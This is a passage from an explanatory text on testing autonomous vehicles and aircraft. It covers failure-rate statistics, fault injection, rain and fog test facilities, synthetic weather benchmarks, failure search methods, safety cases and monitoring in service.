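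Other companies' cars have caused similar trouble. Shepardson (2026), in *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, quotes a letter from the head of NHTSA to developers about robotaxis that "blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters". Local media had reported that a Waymo partially blocked fire trucks' route to a burning apartment building in Dallas in late May. The letter gives no rate per kilometre, but a fleet whose cars stop in their lane in every uncertain situation will block more emergency vehicles as it grows.

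The software needs a list of places where the vehicle should stop only if it has no alternative, such as railway crossings, fire station exits, tunnels and standing water. After the vehicle stops, the software should keep looking for a better position and be able to move the vehicle back or aside when an emergency vehicle approaches.

### Landing automatically

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, but Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it can circle in a safe area until its fuel runs low, when it has to land. Garmin's Autoland system can land small aircraft without a pilot's help. It chooses an airport, flies there, contacts air traffic control with a synthetic voice, lands and stops on the runway.

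Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland and a related emergency descent system engaged automatically when cabin pressure fell too low, according to the operator's statement in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025). Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there.

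Neither pilot was incapacitated, but the system automatically broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. It had detected low cabin pressure, which can make pilots pass out, and reported the expected result as fact. The mistake was on the safe side here because it led controllers to clear the way. A better message would have reported the loss of pressure and listed the pilots' condition as unknown.

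The pilots could have taken back control but chose not to. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes the operator's reasons, which included cloud, mountains, icing and the unexplained loss of pressure. The operator also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function", meaning that the crew had to either leave the whole system engaged or give up all of its help.

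The flight shows that the complete sequence can work in bad weather with a real fault on board, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the sequence will work. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 5%, so confidence in the system has to come mainly from its certification tests. More than 1,700 aircraft now carry Autoland, according to King Air Magazine, but most will never need it.

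The cabin had lost pressure, but the engines, flight controls and navigation that Autoland depends on apparently worked normally. Autoland uses satellite navigation to find the runway, so GPS jamming like that reported before the King Air crash in New Mexico could prevent it from landing the aircraft, even if the pilots were unconscious and had no other fallback.

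## Testing the system and judging the evidence

Even millions of uneventful hours can be weaker evidence of how often a system fails than they seem. Engineers therefore also run tests in which they deliberately introduce faults and bad weather conditions.

### Why operating hours rarely suffice

If a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in n hours is e^(−λn). That chance drops to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show at this confidence level that the rate is below one in a million per hour, a system has to run for about 3 million hours without failing. If it fails once during the test, it needs about 4.7 million hours.

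In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same rule to road deaths. Self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Large fleets can now reach such totals. The 3,791 robotaxis in Waymo's flood recall would log 3 million hours in 79 days if each drove ten hours a day. But the public would be sharing the road with an unproven system during that time, and most of the hours would be in easy conditions. If 1% of the hours were in fog, the fleet would have only 30,000 hours of foggy driving, and having no failures in those hours would show only that the failure rate in fog is below 1 in 10,000 per hour. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also points out that reliable components fail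 too rarely for developers to estimate their failure rates accurately from limited data, so developers should state how uncertain each estimate is.

### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means causing a fault deliberately and recording what the system does. It lets engineers measure how often a fault occurs separately from how often the system misses it. Suppose something blocks a camera lens once in 10,000 hours, and the detector misses 1% of blockages. An undetected blockage then occurs once in a million hours. By the 3/n rule, engineers can support the 1% figure by injecting about 300 blockages without a miss. If the detector misses one, they need about 470.

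Injecting blockages avoids waiting 3 million hours for 300 natural ones, but the rate of natural blockages still has to come from field data. If a fleet has recorded 10 blockages in 100,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 1.7 per 10,000 hours, which raises the bound on the hazard to 1.7 per million hours.

The injected faults also have to be realistic. An opaque black patch is easy to detect, and if the detector misses 10% of the thin mud films that form on real lenses, the hazard is ten times as frequent as engineers would estimate from the test. They also learn nothing about faults they didn't inject. If condensation inside the lens housing blurs the view once in 50,000 hours and the detector misses half of those cases, that alone adds one undetected blockage per 100,000 hours.

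In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) published software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each at four levels of severity. They wrote it partly because public datasets of difficult driving conditions contain mostly bad weather and few hardware, calibration, software or combined faults. Testing every kind at every level 300 times would take 112,800 runs. The software imitates the symptoms of faults in the data, so users still have to check that real faults produce the same symptoms.

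To test how a car would respond to a fault, which recorded data can't show, engineers connect the car's real computer to a simulated car and road. This is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports how often a driving system completed three manoeuvres in such a setup when some of its camera frames were lost.

| Frames lost | Sharp turn | Following a vehicle | Overtaking |
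|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 96.3% | 97.9% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 88.8% | 94.2% | 54.6% |

An engineer who tested only vehicle following would have thought the fault fairly harmless. The percentages are consistent with 240 runs per cell. If so, even the perfect score for turning is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.25%.

FaultGene is a language model that writes such tests. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that it cuts the preparation time for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. Its tests ranked the three manoeuvres in nearly the same order, but with 10% of frames lost, the success rate for overtaking was 62% instead of 55%. The tests are therefore better for finding weak points than for estimating a failure rate.

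Engineers can also skip the sensors and alter the list of objects that the perception software sends to the planner. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) tested this method in simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights, comparing 9,661 crossings with injected errors to 8,695 without. The errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.1 overall. Missed vehicles multiplied them by 5.2 and late information by 1.8. Phantom vehicles multiplied them by 2.2, so false detections can be dangerous as well as inconvenient.

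The planner in that study was deliberately simple and crashed in about 1% of crossings even without injected errors, so the ratios may not apply to a commercial car. The method also bypasses any software that checks the camera or lidar signal, so it can't show whether the system would detect a degraded sensor.

### Rain and fog facilities

Fog chambers and test tracks with sprinklers expose real sensors to real water, but their settings can be misleading. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements at a German facility where a setting of 50 mm/h produced only about 31 mm/h. A developer who trusted the setting might approve a car for rain about 60% heavier than any it had been tested in.

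Xia and colleagues examined another rain facility in more detail. They measured the size and speed of drops at 45 points in an area of 2.4 m by 7.2 m, and compared them with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain. The artificial rain was uneven and contained too many small, slow drops. With the facility on its "drizzle" setting, the two paths through the rain that they judged best were less than 60 cm apart, but one corresponded to 11.5 mm/h of natural rain and the other to 8.3 mm/h.

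One study recommends describing each rain test by the rain measured along the sensor's path, and checking that a lidar responds as it does in natural rain. Its natural-rain samples only go up to 20 mm/h, so the comparison does not cover downpours.

Fog chambers are also often short. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) mentions a widely used model of lidar in fog designed to match measurements from a 30-metre chamber. The example shuttle bus needs its lidar to detect a pedestrian at 32 metres in the thickest fog it may drive in, so its most important test would not fit in that chamber.

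### Synthetic fog and real fog

Synthetic weather is cheaper and easy to repeat. The usual formula for fog in a camera image, used in *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving data, mixes each pixel's clear-weather brightness J with the brightness A of the fog:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object, and β, the density of the fog, is roughly 3 divided by the visibility. At a visibility of 100 m, t is 0.22 for an object 50 m away. If a dark coat has a brightness of 40, the road behind it 120 and the fog 200, the formula gives 164 for the coat and 182 for the road. The difference between them shrinks from 80 to 18.

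A simulator may apply weather effects to only some sensors. According to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), weather in the popular driving simulator CARLA mainly affects the camera, while lidar and radar stay idealised. A car that combines camera and lidar could pass a simulated fog test because the fog does not degrade its lidar.

The corruption benchmarks described earlier also rely on synthetic damage, so it matters how well their results predict performance in real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using neural networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared each network's score on artificially damaged images with its score on real photographs taken in bad conditions. A correlation of 1 would mean the synthetic scores predict the real ones perfectly, and 0 would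 mean they are of no use for predicting them.

| Synthetic damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic damage is, on average, a reliable stand-in for real damage. Relying on it is reasonable when choosing the more robust of two networks, but not when approving one to drive in fog. Scores on synthetic fog account for only about 12% (0.35²) of the variation in scores on real fog, and scores on synthetic frost predict the real-fog scores better.

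A correlation also doesn't show whether a test is too easy. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares detection scores in real fog and snow, recorded around Beijing, with scores in simulated weather. The table gives the scores for cars, out of 100. The "unaltered" column is inferred from scores that stay the same in tests that should not have changed that sensor's data.

| Detector | Unaltered scenes | Simulated fog | Real fog |
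|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 38.8 | 22.7 to 30.6 | 7.9 |
| Lidar | 33.2 | 24.4 | 37.6 |

Simulated fog was much too easy for the camera and seems too hard for the lidar, but the lidar comparison is doubtful. The lidar detector scored higher in real fog than on the unaltered scenes, so the foggy recordings probably contained easier traffic. A fair comparison would require recordings of the same street with and without fog.

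Synthetic weather can also favour the wrong design. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) compared programs that track a camera's position from its images. DPVO did better in 30 of 43 tests with simple image filters, but its rival DROID-SLAM did better in all 33 tests with effects that accounted for the distance of objects. DROID-SLAM was also more accurate on a real rainy drive and a real winter drive. DPVO was more accurate on a real evening drive, although the synthetic lighting tests had favoured DROID-SLAM. There was only one real drive per condition, so the route may explain part of this.

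The third program in that comparison, ORB-SLAM2, returned no usable path in 39 of 101 synthetic tests. The other two always returned a path, but it was often wrong by more than 100 m. Testers need to count missing paths and also measure the errors in returned ones, or they will overlook either ORB-SLAM2's failures or the more dangerous errors of the other two.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

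Random simulation wastes most of its runs on uneventful trips. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, a study of ship collision avoidance, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) distinguish three aims for a more directed search: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, or estimating the probability of failure.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for likely failures in the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the search program adds errors to the car's position as the truck perceives it. For a car 50 m ahead, the errors along the road follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 m.

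The tests used two search methods to find failures. Adaptive stress testing learns by trial and error to cause collisions, and earns a higher reward when the errors it uses are more probable. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far, which produces a wider variety of failures.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
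|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Both methods choose errors that cause crashes, so neither percentage is a crash rate. The stress test's collisions also depended on very improbable errors. If the probabilities are reported as natural logarithms, its errors were typically around 10⁶⁰⁰ times less probable than the diffusion method's, though runs of different lengths may explain part of the gap. The diffusion method's few collisions are therefore probably more useful to the truck's developers. Warner and colleagues judged that the truck could not have braked in time in four of the nine collisions, and attributed the other five to the planner.

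By the 3/n rule, the 2,000 random runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision in 0.15% of such cut-ins. At ten cut-ins a day, that would be one collision every 67 days.

Engineers can estimate the probability of failure with importance sampling, which simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a sudden cut-in happens on 1 trip in 10,000. The engineers include one in half of 1,000 simulated trips, and 20 of those 500 trips end in a crash. The crash rate given a cut-in is 4%, so the rate per trip is 0.04 × 1/10,000, or 4 in a million. At that rate, ordinary simulation would need about 5 million trips to produce 20 crashes. If the 1 in 10,000 figure is wrong, the estimated crash rate per trip will be wrong by the same factor.

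Engineers have long tested aircraft collision avoidance with importance sampling and stress testing. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that neither method guarantees safety, because neither covers every possible encounter. A failure in a simulator may also never happen on the road. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) therefore uses a few tests on the target system to correct the simulator's predictions and choose the next test. On driving, robot-arm and walking-robot tasks, this method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other methods.

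Engineers need to test milder versions of each dangerous scenario as well as the worst case. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that driving software which passes a critical test can still fail a less critical one, because it does not always choose the most suitable manoeuvre. For instance, a car that brakes for a close vehicle might try to pull out ahead of one slightly further away and misjudge the gap.

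### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks one broad claim into narrower ones until a test, an analysis or field data can support each of them. *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Langford, 2022) uses goal structuring notation, which draws these claims and their evidence as a tree. For the blocked lens, part of the tree might look like this.

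| Claim | Evidence | How a reviewer could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Blockages occur at most once in 10,000 hours | Fleet records | Do the records include a winter with salted roads? |
| The detector misses at most 1% of them | 300 injections without a miss | Did the injections include thin mud films? |
| The shuttle stops in time after an alarm | Track tests | Did anyone test a wet road at full load? |

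Challenges to a safety case matter because the people who write it usually want the system to pass. A good reviewer looks for conditions that would make a claim false and asks whether anyone has ruled them out. A reviewer of Hakuto-R's landing software could have asked whether the simulations included the crater rim on the new route.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case. The standard covers the whole life of the product, including maintenance, updates and the people around it. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and developers must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It also requires an independent assessment, and measurements in service that would show whether the safety case rests on wrong assumptions.

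UL 4600 does not prescribe particular tests or set an acceptable crash rate. This lets it cover very different machines, but it also means two companies can meet it with different levels of risk. A reader of a safety case should therefore check the risk target as well as the argument that the system meets it.

Aviation guidance is more specific about learned components. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European regulator EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the data represents those conditions, and keep the final test data separate from the training data. They must then check that the model still performs as required on the aircraft's computer, and monitor it in service. The paper covers systems that assist or work with people; EASA left more autonomous ones for later. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications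 based on this work.

The US regulator's 2024 roadmap separates systems that stop learning before release from those that continue to learn in service. The distinction matters for testing because a system that keeps learning can change after its last test, so the test evidence may no longer describe it.

### An early score for robust autonomy

Perez, Williams and de Lamberterie made an early attempt to quantify robust autonomy in *Evaluation of Robust Autonomy and Implications on UAS Certification and Design*, a 2012 paper on drones. They define robust autonomy as the ability to continue operating despite faults or to shut down safely. They propose testing a drone as an examiner tests a student pilot, by its performance in a range of situations, without looking at how its software makes decisions.

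The score is the probability that some quantity, such as position error, stays within its limits for a whole mission:

P(success) = sum over all weather and faults of P(weather) × P(fault) × P(success given both)

In Perez and colleagues' example, a simulated 28 kg drone approaches its landing area in one of three wind strengths, with working controls or a failure in one of four actuators. They ran 100 simulations for each of the 15 combinations. The drone had a 98% probability of staying within its airspeed limit, but only a 76% probability of staying within 5 m of its planned horizontal position. It took about 12 seconds on average to detect a fault and adapt. They suggest speeding this up before buying more reliable actuators.

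Their own figures imply that the position score would rise only from 76% to 81% even if the actuators never failed, because the healthy drone also often drifted off course in wind. Separating the causes of error in this way is the most useful part of the method, since it shows engineers which improvements would help.

The score leaves out any fault that nobody listed, and it treats weather and faults as independent, though icy weather can block a probe. The worked example measures continued flight but not safe shutdown, though the definition includes both and the paper lists the ability to land as a possible measure. Perez and colleagues leave it to the aviation authorities to set the passing score.

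Later work has mostly developed parts of this idea separately. Search methods look for dangerous combinations beyond a fixed grid of 15, runtime assurance tests the fallback more directly, and safety cases record the assumptions that a single score does not show. For drones, European regulators now use a risk assessment called SORA, which requires stronger evidence where a crash or a collision with another aircraft would endanger more people. The 2012 score does not appear to have become a certification requirement.

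### Monitoring in service

Testing before release can't cover unknown uncertainty, so developers have to keep collecting evidence while the system is in service. Crashes are too rare to be the main signal, but a rise in near misses can alert developers to a problem before anyone is hurt. If near misses normally occur at a rate of 10 per 100,000 hours, chance alone would produce 20 or more in the next 100,000 hours only about 0.3% of the time.

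Warner and colleagues use two measures of near misses that also suit real vehicles. One is the time to collision if neither vehicle changes speed, with 1.5 s as the limit. The other is the braking needed to avoid a collision, with 7 m/s² as the limit for their truck. If a truck closes on a slower car at 10 m/s with a gap of 12 m, the time to collision is 1.2 s, but braking at 4.2 m/s² would be enough, so this is a near miss only by the first measure.

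Both measures rely on the system's own estimate of where other vehicles are. The records should therefore also include events that point to a bad estimate:

- sensors that disagree, and readings that the software rejects or readmits;
- alarms for poor visibility, with the weather at the time;
- every switch to a fallback, and where the vehicle stopped;
- objects that appear suddenly at close range;
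- interventions by a driver or remote operator.

A vehicle's records are incomplete if it saves data only when an event such as braking triggers a recording. Suppose a camera misses 20 pedestrians in fog, and 18 of them are standing safely on the pavement. The car drives past those 18 without braking, so it saves nothing, and the developer finds 2 misses instead of 20. More seriously, gaps in Tesla's data may have kept the American regulator from learning of some crashes in poor visibility. Developers can reduce the problem by also saving randomly chosen stretches of driving. Reviewers can then trace each pedestrian back from the moment they become clearly visible and mark the earlier images in which the software missed them.

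Two reviewers can estimate how many failures both of them overlooked. If one finds 40 pedestrians that the system missed, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together they have found 50, so about 10 remain. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but in fog they tend to overlook the same faint figures, so the true number is probably higher.

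Evidence from service and testing applies to the version of the system that produced it. The A320 software that Airbus withdrew in 2025 ran on the same hardware as earlier, unaffected versions, but their good record did not apply to it. Developers should repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the perception software, the estimator, an alarm threshold, a sensor or its mounting, and whenever they extend the operational design domain. They can skip a test only if they can show that the change does not affect its result.

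Repeating the tests is practical. Yuan and Kurdahi allow 12 minutes for each hardware-in-the-loop run, so 300 injected blockages would take 60 hours on one test bench. Search programs can also be reused. Sitorus and colleagues report that theirs still worked after they replaced the ship's collision-avoidance system with another version.

However, the injected faults should not be the same in every test. If the detector misses 5 of 300 blockages and the developers adjust it until it catches those 5, a perfect score on the same 300 no longer supports the 1% figure. They need to test the adjusted detector on 300 new blockages.
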